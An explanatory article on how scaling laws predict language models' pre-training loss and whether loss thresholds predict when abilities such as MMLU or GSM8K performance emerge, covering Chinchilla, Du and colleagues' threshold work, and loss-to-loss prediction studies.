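# Scaling laws and pre-training loss as predictors of when language models gain new abilities

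## What scaling laws predict, and what it means for an ability to appear

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. In pre-training, developers run a very large amount of text through the network and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probabilities of the pieces that actually come next. The average error that remains is the pre-training loss. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict this loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text. They are accurate enough for developers to estimate the loss of a large training run from a set of small ones.

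Nobody can tell from a model's loss whether it can add three-digit numbers or answer law exam questions. Some abilities improve gradually as models grow, while others have seemed to be missing from every small model and then to appear in a large one. Researchers disagree about whether loss can be used to predict when that will happen, and about how sudden the change really is.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

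The pieces of text are tokens: whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Take a text of four tokens, and suppose the model gave the tokens that actually occurred probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms the four penalties are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 2.77, and their average is 1.73 nats per token, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. That average is the cross-entropy loss:

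L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.73, or about 5.66. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as the geometric mean of the number of real choices the model has at each token. In the example, the model was in effect choosing among 2, 4, 8 and 16 options, and the geometric mean of those numbers is also about 5.66.

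Dividing the loss by ln 2 converts it from 1.73 nats to 2.5 bits per token, and multiplying that by the number of tokens per byte of text gives bits per byte. *The Life of a Token* (2026) estimates that English has roughly four bytes per token, so the four tokens would take up about 16 bytes, which gives 2.5 × 4/16 = 0.625 bits per byte.

People use this last unit, bits per byte, because tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ. A tokenizer with a large vocabulary cuts a page into fewer and longer tokens, each harder to guess, so the loss per token is higher even if the model predicts the page just as well. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) treats bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo dispute this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026). An untrained model that spreads its probability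 evenly over V tokens has a loss of log₂ V bits per token. A larger vocabulary raises that loss and lowers the number of tokens per byte, but the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the untrained model's bits per byte is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000, so one untrained model can score better than another because of its vocabulary size.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also looked at trained models that shared a 24-layer design and the same training documents but used 85 different tokenizers. They compared each model's bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks with its benchmark scores. A perfect link would give a correlation of −1, but the correlations ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on mathematical word problems. Noise probably explains some of this, since scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as between repeated runs. But the grammar test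 was the least noisy of the four and had the weakest correlation. Loss comparisons are therefore safest among models that share a tokenizer.

### The law for loss

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the network design behind most language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), which means that each doubling of one of these multiplied the loss by the same factor. Some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. When data was plentiful, the exponent for model size was 0.076, so doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. Kaplan and colleagues also gave the usual estimate of compute, about six operations per parameter per training token, with two to process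 the token and four to learn from it.

Two years later DeepMind published the version most people now use. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would pay this much, and E should equal the entropy of the text. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a network of limited size. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on a limited sample.

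The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, N is 70 billion parameters and D is 1.4 trillion tokens. The size term is 406.4/4,868, or 0.083, and the data term is 410.7/2,517, or 0.163. Adding 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94 nats per token, which is a perplexity of about 7.

The two groups disagreed about how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both in equal proportion, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier group's use of one learning-rate schedule for all training lengths, which made short runs look worse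 than necessary, and partly to its reliance on very small models. To test their approach, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every task.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published figure and found that the formula printed in the 2022 paper did not fit them. One reason was that the paper rounded β, which should have been 0.2849. At typical dataset sizes, this rounding inflates the data term by about 13%. The other reason was that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which a lead author of the 2022 paper confirmed. The table applies each set of constants to Chinchilla.

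| Constants | Floor E | Size term | Data term | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The corrected constants barely change the total predicted loss, but they change how it splits between the floor and the part that more training could remove. The removable part is 0.25 nats with the printed constants and 0.16 with the corrected ones. The formula is therefore reliable for predicting the loss of a model near the range of the data, but much less reliable for predicting how far the loss can still fall. The advice about budgets held up better. The corrected fit again gives about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the faulty one had implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla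 Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts behind the original fit were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%, but still got the same ratio.

The ratio of 20 is optimal only for minimising the loss on a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often go far past it on purpose, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Compute alone therefore does not determine the loss. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same compute, but the formula gives Gopher a loss 0.03 to 0.06 nats higher than Chinchilla's, depending on the constants used.

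No accepted theory explains why the loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). The power law also depends on careful training. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each model size, they could see no law. With 256 combinations, they got an accurate one. They still warn that small errors compound in extrapolations from models that small.

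### What counts as an ability appearing

A downstream task tests something a user might want a model to do, rather than how well it predicts general text. A common example is MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so the chance level, the score expected from guessing, is 25%. For three-digit addition, where the model has to write out the answer, the chance level is practically zero. The onset of an ability is the point in scale, training or loss at which the score first rises clearly above chance. Onset can come long before the ability is useful. For example, a model that gets 8% of its sums right is past the onset for addition but is far too inaccurate to use as a calculator.

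Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a plot of score against scale, the score stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above chance. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, report that researchers use this definition most, though some would reserve the word for cases where the network has been shown to reorganise internally. A later version of the definition uses pre-training loss instead of model size.

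Many of the early examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Its organisers had already devised two scores for each task, "linearity" for steady improvement with scale and "breakthroughness" for a jump. One task Wei and colleagues took from it tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² operations of training compute. The score of LaMDA, a Google model, didn't rise sharply until 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations.

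Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With a single worked example in the prompt, GPT-3's scores stayed flat as the model grew, and were no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested a different kind of network. Google then trained PaLM without such a change, using 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute. PaLM scored above chance, so GPT-3's developers had been wrong to take the flat scores as a sign that the design needed to change.

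The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion were near chance, while PaLM with 62 billion parameters, trained with less compute, was above it. They suggest better data and some architectural differences as possible reasons, but nobody had run the experiment that would separate the two.

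### Smooth loss, uneven abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) observed in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, that developers could predict a large model's loss but not its particular abilities. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit addition problems right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, and the full model scored 60%.

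These comparisons have large gaps in them. GPT-3's size goes up thirteenfold between the last two points on addition, and Gopher's more than fortyfold, so a fairly gradual rise could look like a leap. Even so, the contrast with the loss is striking. For models of 13 and 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens each, the Chinchilla formula gives losses only about 0.09 nats apart. (GPT-3 had different training data and a different tokenizer, so that number is a rough guide.)

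A model's average loss can fall smoothly while its performance on one task jumps, because a single task may contribute very little to the average. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to the weather on a given day. As an invented example, suppose one token in a million of general text is the answer to a sum, and the model's probability for the right answer rises tenfold. The loss on that token falls by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000023 nats, which is too little to see on a loss curve. This doesn't explain why a jump happens on one task and not on another, or when it happens.

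Forecasting ability from scale therefore takes two steps, predicting loss from compute and then task score from loss. The evidence for the first step is strong, as long as the larger model follows the same training recipe as the smaller ones and splits its compute between parameters and tokens in a known way. For the second step, there is good evidence that lower loss goes with better scores on average. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, tracked its loss on the training text with a roughly constant gap. Chinchilla had a slightly lower predicted loss than Gopher and scored higher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it scored lower on four, including formal logic and college mathematics. No formula for predicting the score on a single task is nearly as well established as the scaling law for loss.

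Wei and colleagues found a complication in the second link. On six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still at chance. This finding is one source of the later claim that emergence comes from the choice of metric. They added that the improving loss did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

### Three separate questions

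A small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly can reach the same loss. If they also get the same task scores, loss can stand in for size, data and compute together, and it makes sense to speak of a loss threshold, a value above which a task score stays at chance and below which it rises. If their scores differ, a forecast of loss is little help in predicting abilities. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) contains an early hint of such a threshold: on six "breakthrough" tasks from BIG-bench, scores rose sharply once perplexity on held-out text fell below 8 (a loss of 2.08 nats).

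Forecasting how a visible ability will grow is ordinary extrapolation. Some models already score above chance, so a forecaster can fit a curve to their scores. The forecast can fail if the curve has the wrong shape or doesn't hold beyond those scores. A successful forecast of this kind is evidence about how predictable abilities are once they have begun to appear.

Forecasting when an ability will appear is much harder if no model shows it yet, because the models' scores carry almost no information. If twenty models all score 25% on a four-option test, which is chance, the ability could appear at the next size up, at a thousand times the compute, or never. The forecaster needs some other measurement that changes before the score does.

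Even if an ability begins at the same loss in models of every size, that loss is unknown until a model has crossed it. For example, someone with GPT-3's results on Word in Context could have estimated the loss of a model trained with eight times the compute, but would have had no threshold to compare it with.

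## Models compared at the same pre-training loss

Researchers use checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save part-way through training, to test whether models with the same loss also get the same task scores. They can compare a small model late in training with a large one early in training.

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* made this comparison with Meta's OPT models, which were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens with the same tokenizer. The team took checkpoints from six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and averaged each checkpoint's accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. The curves for the six sizes largely overlapped when the team plotted average accuracy against perplexity on held-out text, but separated when they plotted it against training compute. At equal compute, smaller models did better than larger ones,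 which had seen far fewer tokens by that point, with the smallest model as the only exception.

Models with the same perplexity also tended to be improving on mostly the same tokens, whatever their size. The team had to construct an exception. They combined a model of 125 million parameters with one of 30 billion to generate text with a high probability under the small model and a low one under the large model. As training went on, the smallest model kept getting better at predicting this text, while the larger models eventually got worse. So two models can have the same average loss and still differ in how well they predict particular kinds of text.

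The OPT checkpoints also show how loss can fall for a long time without accuracy improving. In a multiple-choice test, the model picks the option it gives the highest probability. For most of training, the correct and incorrect options became more likely together, as they would if a model were learning how exam answers are usually worded. On the six "breakthrough" tasks, the gap in probability between correct and incorrect options began to widen in the two largest models at a perplexity of about 8, which is also when accuracy started rising. Accuracy on these tasks had seemed to jump when people compared only finished models, but the rise looked fairly smooth with the intermediate checkpoints included.

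### Three long training runs

OPT's developers had stopped at 300 billion tokens, and an average over 74 tasks can hide differences between individual tasks. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained their own models for much longer and looked at each task separately. They trained three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 3, 3 and 2.5 trillion tokens respectively. All three shared a tokenizer and a corpus with four parts English to one part Chinese, and their architecture was nearly the same as that of Meta's LLaMA models. The team saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, or roughly 60 to 70 per model.

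They measured loss on the training text instead of on a held-out sample. This should make little difference, because 93.4% of the documents appeared only once in training, so the models were nearly always predicting text they had not seen.

Six of the twelve tests were in English, and each had a Chinese counterpart. The table gives two correlations between score and loss over all the checkpoints. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points are to a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how consistently a lower loss goes with a higher score, whatever the shape of the curve.

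| Kind of task | English test (Pearson / Spearman) | Chinese test (Pearson / Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | TriviaQA (−0.994 / −0.996) | NLPCC-KBQA (−0.982 / −0.984) |
| Choosing the likely next event | HellaSwag (−0.994 / −0.996) | ClozeT (−0.985 / −0.986) |
| Questions about a given passage | RACE (−0.963 / −0.977) | C3 (−0.993 / −0.988) |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande (−0.988 / −0.978) | CLUEWSC (−0.972 / −0.947) |
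| Exam questions | MMLU (−0.903 / −0.804) | C-Eval (−0.884 / −0.831) |
| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K (−0.874 / −0.975) | GSM8K-Chinese (−0.829 / −0.948) |

Loss falls and scores rise in any training run that goes well, so the two would correlate strongly even if every model size had its own curve. But on each task, the points from all three sizes fell along one curve, which is better evidence than the high correlations. On TriviaQA, Du and colleagues could not tell the sizes apart at a loss of about 2.0. When they plotted the same scores against compute, the points from different sizes separated on most tasks.

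Two models could reach the same average loss with one better at history and the other better at code, so the curves did not have to overlap. The overlap suggests that models trained on the same data in the same way have similar strengths and weaknesses, at least as far as these tasks can detect. A single loss on the mixed corpus also tracked the scores in both English and Chinese.

### Four tasks that start late

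On eight of the twelve tasks, scores improved from the beginning. On MMLU, C-Eval and the two versions of GSM8K, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token (a perplexity of about 9), after which their scores climbed gradually. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model got past chance, which means that a small model can gain these abilities if it trains for long enough, whereas the usual definition of emergence limits them to larger models.

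A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is worse than a finished model trained on the same number of tokens, because developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. Du and colleagues therefore trained another 28 models from scratch, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. The models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. On the eight easier tasks, their results again fell largely on shared curves. On the other four, all of them scored close to chance. One of the 28 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens, so a model of that size apparently starts to do better than chance on these four tasks somewhere between 500 billion and 3 trillion tokens.

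The 28 extra models thus support the claim about shared curves much more than the claim about a shared threshold. None of them crossed the threshold, so the estimate of its location depends on three training runs. The evidence is also weaker than the number of tasks suggests, because some of the tasks are similar. MMLU and C-Eval are both collections of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K-Chinese is a machine translation of GSM8K that people then corrected, so it is less surprising that the tasks in each pair start to improve at about the same loss. Du and colleagues do not explain the more surprising result that exams and mathematical word problems also start to improve at about the same loss. They also tested their main models on three BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, and found a bend in those curves too. The bends on MMLU and C-Eval remained when they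 replaced accuracy with continuous metrics.

The table contains a hint that the start is less sharp in mathematics than in the exams. If a score only wobbles around chance before the threshold, the order of the scores in that stretch is random, which weakens the Spearman correlation. For MMLU it is −0.804, but for GSM8K it is −0.975 over the same checkpoints. GSM8K scores may therefore have been creeping up before the visible bend. (A long series of scores at exactly zero would also weaken the correlation less than random wobbling does, so this is only a hint.)

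Du and colleagues think the late tasks improve later because they are harder. RACE and MMLU both consist of multiple-choice exam questions, with worked examples in the prompt, but RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires the model to know the material already. If difficulty is the explanation, the eight easier tasks may also have thresholds, at losses higher than any plotted.

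### Models from other developers

To check whether the shared curves were specific to their own models, Du and colleagues looked at two other model families. For LLaMA, they took the losses and the scores on six question-answering and common-sense tasks from the figures in Meta's paper. Most of the points for the models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters followed a single trend. The exception was the largest model during the first 10% of its training tokens, when its loss was above 1.8 and it did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suggest that Meta had smoothed the published curves, which would distort the early points most, but they could not check this because Meta had not released the checkpoints. The exception deserves some weight because the claim is tested by comparing a large model early in training with smaller models later in training.

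The other family was Pythia, a set of open models with published checkpoints. Du and colleagues calculated each checkpoint's loss on the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, and compared it with the published scores on six tasks. On each task, models of different sizes followed the same curve. Neither family could be used to test the threshold, because even the largest Pythia model is at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and there were no LLaMA curves for those tests.

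In all these comparisons, the models within a family share their data and tokenizer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public models from different organisations, which differed in tokenizer, training data and, in a few cases, architecture. To put the models on one scale, they measured how well each could compress the same new text. A program can use a model's predictions to compress text into a file in which each token takes up about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The file's size in bits is therefore the model's total loss on the text. Dividing it by the number of characters gives bits per character, a measure similar to bits per byte.

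Average scores on 12 benchmarks fell almost linearly as bits per character rose. The correlation was −0.93, and scores typically differed from the line by about 3 percentage points, no more than a change in prompt wording can cause. The correlation was similarly strong for several individual benchmarks, including TriviaQA (−0.951) and MMLU (−0.890).

Huang and colleagues measured loss on text that matched each task: web pages for knowledge and common sense, Python code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematics. When they tried web pages for mathematics, or code for knowledge, the correlation between loss and scores was much weaker. Replacing web pages with textbooks strengthened the correlation for MMLU from −0.890 to −0.930. The relevant loss is therefore the loss on text that resembles the task, and average loss on a general corpus works as a substitute as long as the two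 fall together.

A few models did better than their compression would suggest. Huang and colleagues left Alibaba's three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because the models predicted some benchmark questions suspiciously well, a sign that the questions had been in their training data. The DeepSeek-Coder models scored above the fitted line in programming. Huang and colleagues suspected the cause was private training data similar to the tests, but they could not check.

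The straight line gives little information about when models first gain an ability. Huang and colleagues chose well-trained models that already had the abilities in question, and they warn that their result may not hold for models that don't. The line must flatten at some point, because a score can't fall below chance on average however badly a model compresses text, but the models in the study all perform too well to show where.

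### From a loss threshold to a model size

Du and colleagues used their results to redefine emergence. On their definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower pre-training loss have it. They write the score, rescaled so that chance is zero, as

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η (eta) is the threshold, and f is a function that increases as the loss falls. The definition can explain why abilities seemed to appear at a particular model size. If every model trains on the same amount of text, a scaling law gives the loss as

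L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, N₀ and α are fitted constants, and L∞ is the loss of an infinitely large model trained on that amount of text. A model gets past the threshold if L(N) is less than η, so

(N₀/N)^α < η − L∞

Raising both sides to the power 1/α gives N₀/N < (η − L∞)^(1/α), and rearranging gives the size a model has to exceed:

N* = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Below N* the score stays at chance, and above it the score rises, which is the pattern that Wei and colleagues reported.

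The amount of training text affects the size at which an ability appears because it changes L∞, the loss an infinitely large model would reach. For example, the printed Chinchilla constants can be applied to an invented task with a threshold of 2.0 nats. With 1.4 trillion training tokens, L∞ is 1.85 nats and the ability appears at about 13 billion parameters. With 300 billion tokens, L∞ is 1.94 and the ability doesn't appear until about 200 billion parameters. With 100 billion tokens, L∞ is 2.03, which is above the threshold, so no model would show the ability. An ability can therefore appear at very different sizes in different model families even if its loss threshold is the same. This could account for some of the differences between LaMDA, GPT-3 and PaLM, although those models also differed in their data, and their losses are not directly comparable.

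The formula also shows how precisely a forecaster would need to know the threshold. Suppose developers divide their compute between parameters and tokens in the best way. The part of the loss that more training could remove then shrinks as a power of compute, and with the printed Chinchilla exponents the power is −αβ/(α + β), or −0.154. The compute needed to reach a threshold is proportional to

(η − E)^(−1/0.154), or about (η − E)^(−6.5)

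where E is the irreducible loss, the floor in the Chinchilla formula.

If the threshold is 0.5 nats above E but a forecaster places it 0.55 nats above, the compute estimate is (0.55/0.5)^(−6.5), or 0.54 times the true requirement. Placing the threshold 0.05 nats too low makes the estimate about twice the true requirement. The same error changes the estimate proportionally more when the threshold is closer to E. If the threshold is only 0.2 nats above E, placing it 0.05 nats too high gives an estimate of less than a quarter of the true requirement.

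An error of 0.05 nats is small by the standards of this research. Du and colleagues give their threshold as "about 2.2", which could mean anything from 2.15 to 2.25. If the irreducible loss for their corpus were 1.7, reaching 2.15 would take 3.7 times as much compute as reaching 2.25. The corrections to the Chinchilla constants showed that the irreducible loss is also uncertain, although a different estimate of it comes with different exponents, which offset some of the change.

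### One task with two thresholds

In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) looked for loss thresholds in a problem simple enough to calculate the best possible predictions. They trained small transformers on sequences of five-number vectors. Within a sequence, the same matrix turns each vector into the next, so a model that has seen enough of the sequence can in principle predict the rest exactly. Each training example mixed pieces of several sequences, with a label before each piece showing which sequence it came from. The labels changed from one example to the next, so the models could not memorise them.

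The test gave a model the beginnings of several labeled sequences, then repeated one label, and the model had to continue that sequence. To predict the first vector after the repeated label, the model had to use the label, because nothing else indicated which sequence to continue. For the second vector, it could use the easier method of identifying the sequence from the first.

The models learned to predict the second vector much earlier than the first. Daniels and colleagues trained four sizes, and the larger ones acquired both skills after fewer training examples. But when the team plotted the errors against loss on held-out data, the differences between sizes mostly disappeared. In one version of the test, all four sizes began to improve at predicting the first vector at a loss of about 0.065, and the second at just over 0.1. These losses are mean squared errors, so they can't be compared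 with losses in nats. In another version, the smallest model began to predict the first vector at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others did.

This independently supports the idea that loss determines when an ability begins, in a setting very unlike exam questions. But it also complicates the idea, because continuing a sequence, which looks like a single ability, had two parts that began at different losses. A benchmark such as GSM8K could well involve more than two, since a model has to understand a question, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. The bend in its curve might then show only the loss at which the model gained the last part it needed.

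The experiment was very small, with a main model of 2.4 million parameters, and every model trained on the same kind of artificial data. The training examples reused a fixed library of sequences, which the larger models eventually began to memorise. Their loss on the training sequences kept falling while their loss on new ones rose, so it matters which loss people measure. Du and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their models saw most documents only once.

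### Finding a threshold afterwards

Du and colleagues say that nobody can predict these abilities by extrapolating the scores of models with higher loss. For example, their model with 32 billion parameters used about 50 times as much compute as any of their 28 smaller models. A forecaster could have used the smaller models to estimate its loss and extend the rising curve on TriviaQA, but their MMLU scores didn't reveal a threshold at a loss of 2.2. Finding that threshold required the long training runs, the largest of which used 2,048 processors for 20 days.

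A known threshold is still useful to a developer who plans to train more models in the same way. The developer can estimate how much compute the next model will need to perform above chance, within the margins of error above, and can choose between training a large model briefly and a small one for longer. The developer can't tell from the threshold whether other abilities will appear at lower losses, and Du and colleagues warn that further tipping points at larger scales are not guaranteed.

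The figure of 2.2 is specific to Du and colleagues' corpus and tokenizer. Its closeness to the OPT threshold of 2.08 nats means little, because the two values come from different text split into different tokens. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model's loss on one public set of documents and correcting for vocabulary size. Huang and colleagues used a roughly similar measure, but none of their models was near the point where an ability first appears.

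Even on a common scale, pre-training loss alone might not be enough to predict when a model gains an ability. Du and colleagues trained each model once, but *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that Pythia models of the same size could acquire the same capability at different points in training when only the random seed differed. Du and colleagues also never changed the corpus, and loss can stop predicting task scores when the data changes. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes three versions of a second stage of training. From one version to the next, the final loss fell but the task scores got worse, possibly because the training data had drifted away from what the tasks required.

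## Experiments that change the data, the architecture or the training method

Comparisons within one model family can't show whether the data, the tokenizer or the network design has to stay the same for equal loss to mean equal ability. Testing this requires training new models and changing one of the three at a time. Several researchers have done this using loss-to-loss laws, fitted curves that predict a model's loss on one text or task from its loss on another.

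### The loss-to-loss law

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six corpora. One corpus was web pages selected for educational value (FineWeb-Edu), another was mostly mathematics and science (ProofPile 2), and another was computer code (StarCoder). If a model had been trained on corpus x, its loss on some other text or task y followed the curve

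L_y = K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x is the model's loss on its training corpus x, and E_x is the irreducible loss on that corpus, like E in the Chinchilla formula. E_y is the loss on y of an ideal model of corpus x, with unlimited size and data. It can be well above the loss that a model trained on y would reach, because a model can't learn everything about code from English web pages, for example.

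K and κ (kappa) describe how the loss on y changes as the loss on x falls. K sets the scale. If κ is 1, the two losses fall in proportion. If κ is above 1, further progress on x brings less and less progress on y, as happened when models trained on English were tested on code. If κ is below 1, further progress on x brings more and more progress on y, which was the usual pattern for downstream tasks.

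For multiple-choice tasks, L_y is the model's loss on the text of the correct answer, given the question. It does not depend on the incorrect answers. The table applies the published constants for models trained on FineWeb-Edu to two such tasks, HellaSwag and a set of school science questions called ARC-Easy.

| Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on HellaSwag answers (K = 0.93, κ = 1.08, E_y = 2.12) | Loss on ARC-Easy answers (K = 4.68, κ = 0.36, E_y = 0.07) |
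|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 3.05 | 4.75 |
| 2.47 | 2.56 | 3.72 |
| 2.22 | 2.33 | 2.91 |

On HellaSwag, the loss on the answers falls slightly less than the training loss does. On ARC-Easy, it falls about twice as fast as the training loss between the first two rows and about three times as fast between the last two. This improvement accelerates, but it doesn't begin suddenly at any point on the curve. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that material like ARC-Easy is rare in the training text, so models learn to predict it only when they are large or late in training.

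The curves remained accurate for 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with 20 times the compute of the largest models used in the fits. The weakest part is probably the two floors, E_x and E_y, which have to be estimated by extending a scaling law to infinite model size and data. The team expects errors in these estimates to cause most of the failures at larger scales.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

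Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested what changes these curves. They trained models of up to 420 million parameters with two designs, Llama and Mamba. Llama is a transformer, which uses attention to compare each token with the earlier ones. Mamba is a state-space model, which instead carries forward a running summary of the text. They trained each design on FineWeb-Edu, on C4 (a general web corpus), and on a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. They added public models with up to 20 billion parameters, for a total of more than 6,000 checkpoints.

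They then compared groups of models that matched in everything except one factor. If both groups fell on the same curve, that factor made no difference to how loss on general text translated into loss on the tasks. (It could still make a big difference to how much compute a model needed to reach a given loss.)

Changing the pre-training data moved the curve by an average of 0.11 bits per byte, measured by the area between the fitted curves. Changing the tokenizer, architecture, model size, optimizer settings or context length moved it by 0.01 or less. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted the curve slightly.

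Four of their models show the pattern well. Each has about 420 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens. Their losses on FineWeb-Edu, which was not in any of their training data, are nearly the same. The last four columns give the loss per token on the correct answers to each test. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

| Model | Training corpus | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
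|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Pile | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
| Llama | Pile | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

The two designs give mostly similar results when trained on the same corpus. Results differ between the two corpora, but neither corpus is better overall. Models trained on C4 do better on HellaSwag and PIQA, while those trained on the Pile do better on ARC-Easy and MMLU. So no single number for loss on general text, however corrected, can rank these models on all four benchmarks. Measuring every model's loss on the same public documents, as Du and colleagues proposed, wouldn't solve this.

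Losses match less closely between architectures on single tasks than on average. When trained on FineWeb-Edu to a loss of 2.90 on that corpus, Mamba had a loss of 5.27 on ARC-Easy answers and Llama had a loss of 5.73. This gap is larger than any ARC-Easy gap between corpora in the table above.

In one unexplained deviation, some public models with 1.7 billion parameters fell clearly off the curve for other models with the same data and architecture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues noticed that these models used weight tying, in which the same parameters represent the incoming tokens and produce the predictions for the next one, while their own models used a separate set for each. Weight tying might explain the deviation, but they did not test this. They also cite earlier work in which developers built up a model gradually, starting from the layers of a smaller one, and found that this changed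 how perplexity translated into accuracy. The finding that training methods hardly matter therefore applies to the common methods that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried.

### Loss on the answer is not accuracy

These laws predict the loss on the correct answer, and a model can lower that loss without answering more questions correctly. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, yet the law fits their losses on it as closely as their losses on the other tasks.

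The reason is that accuracy also depends on the probabilities the model gives the incorrect answers. Suppose a test asks for one of four letters. A model that has never seen the format might give the correct letter a probability of 1%, which is a loss of 4.6 nats. Once it has learned to answer with one of the four letters, it might give each of them 25%, which lowers its loss to 1.39 nats even though it is still guessing. The OPT checkpoints behaved similarly for most of their training.

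Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried to fit the same kind of curve to error rates. In a power law, the error rate keeps rising with the loss, but real error rates level off at chance, so the fits were systematically wrong on several tasks, including HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. Adding a fourth constant for the chance level helped on HellaSwag and MMLU, but the team suspected that it biased the results on some other tasks.

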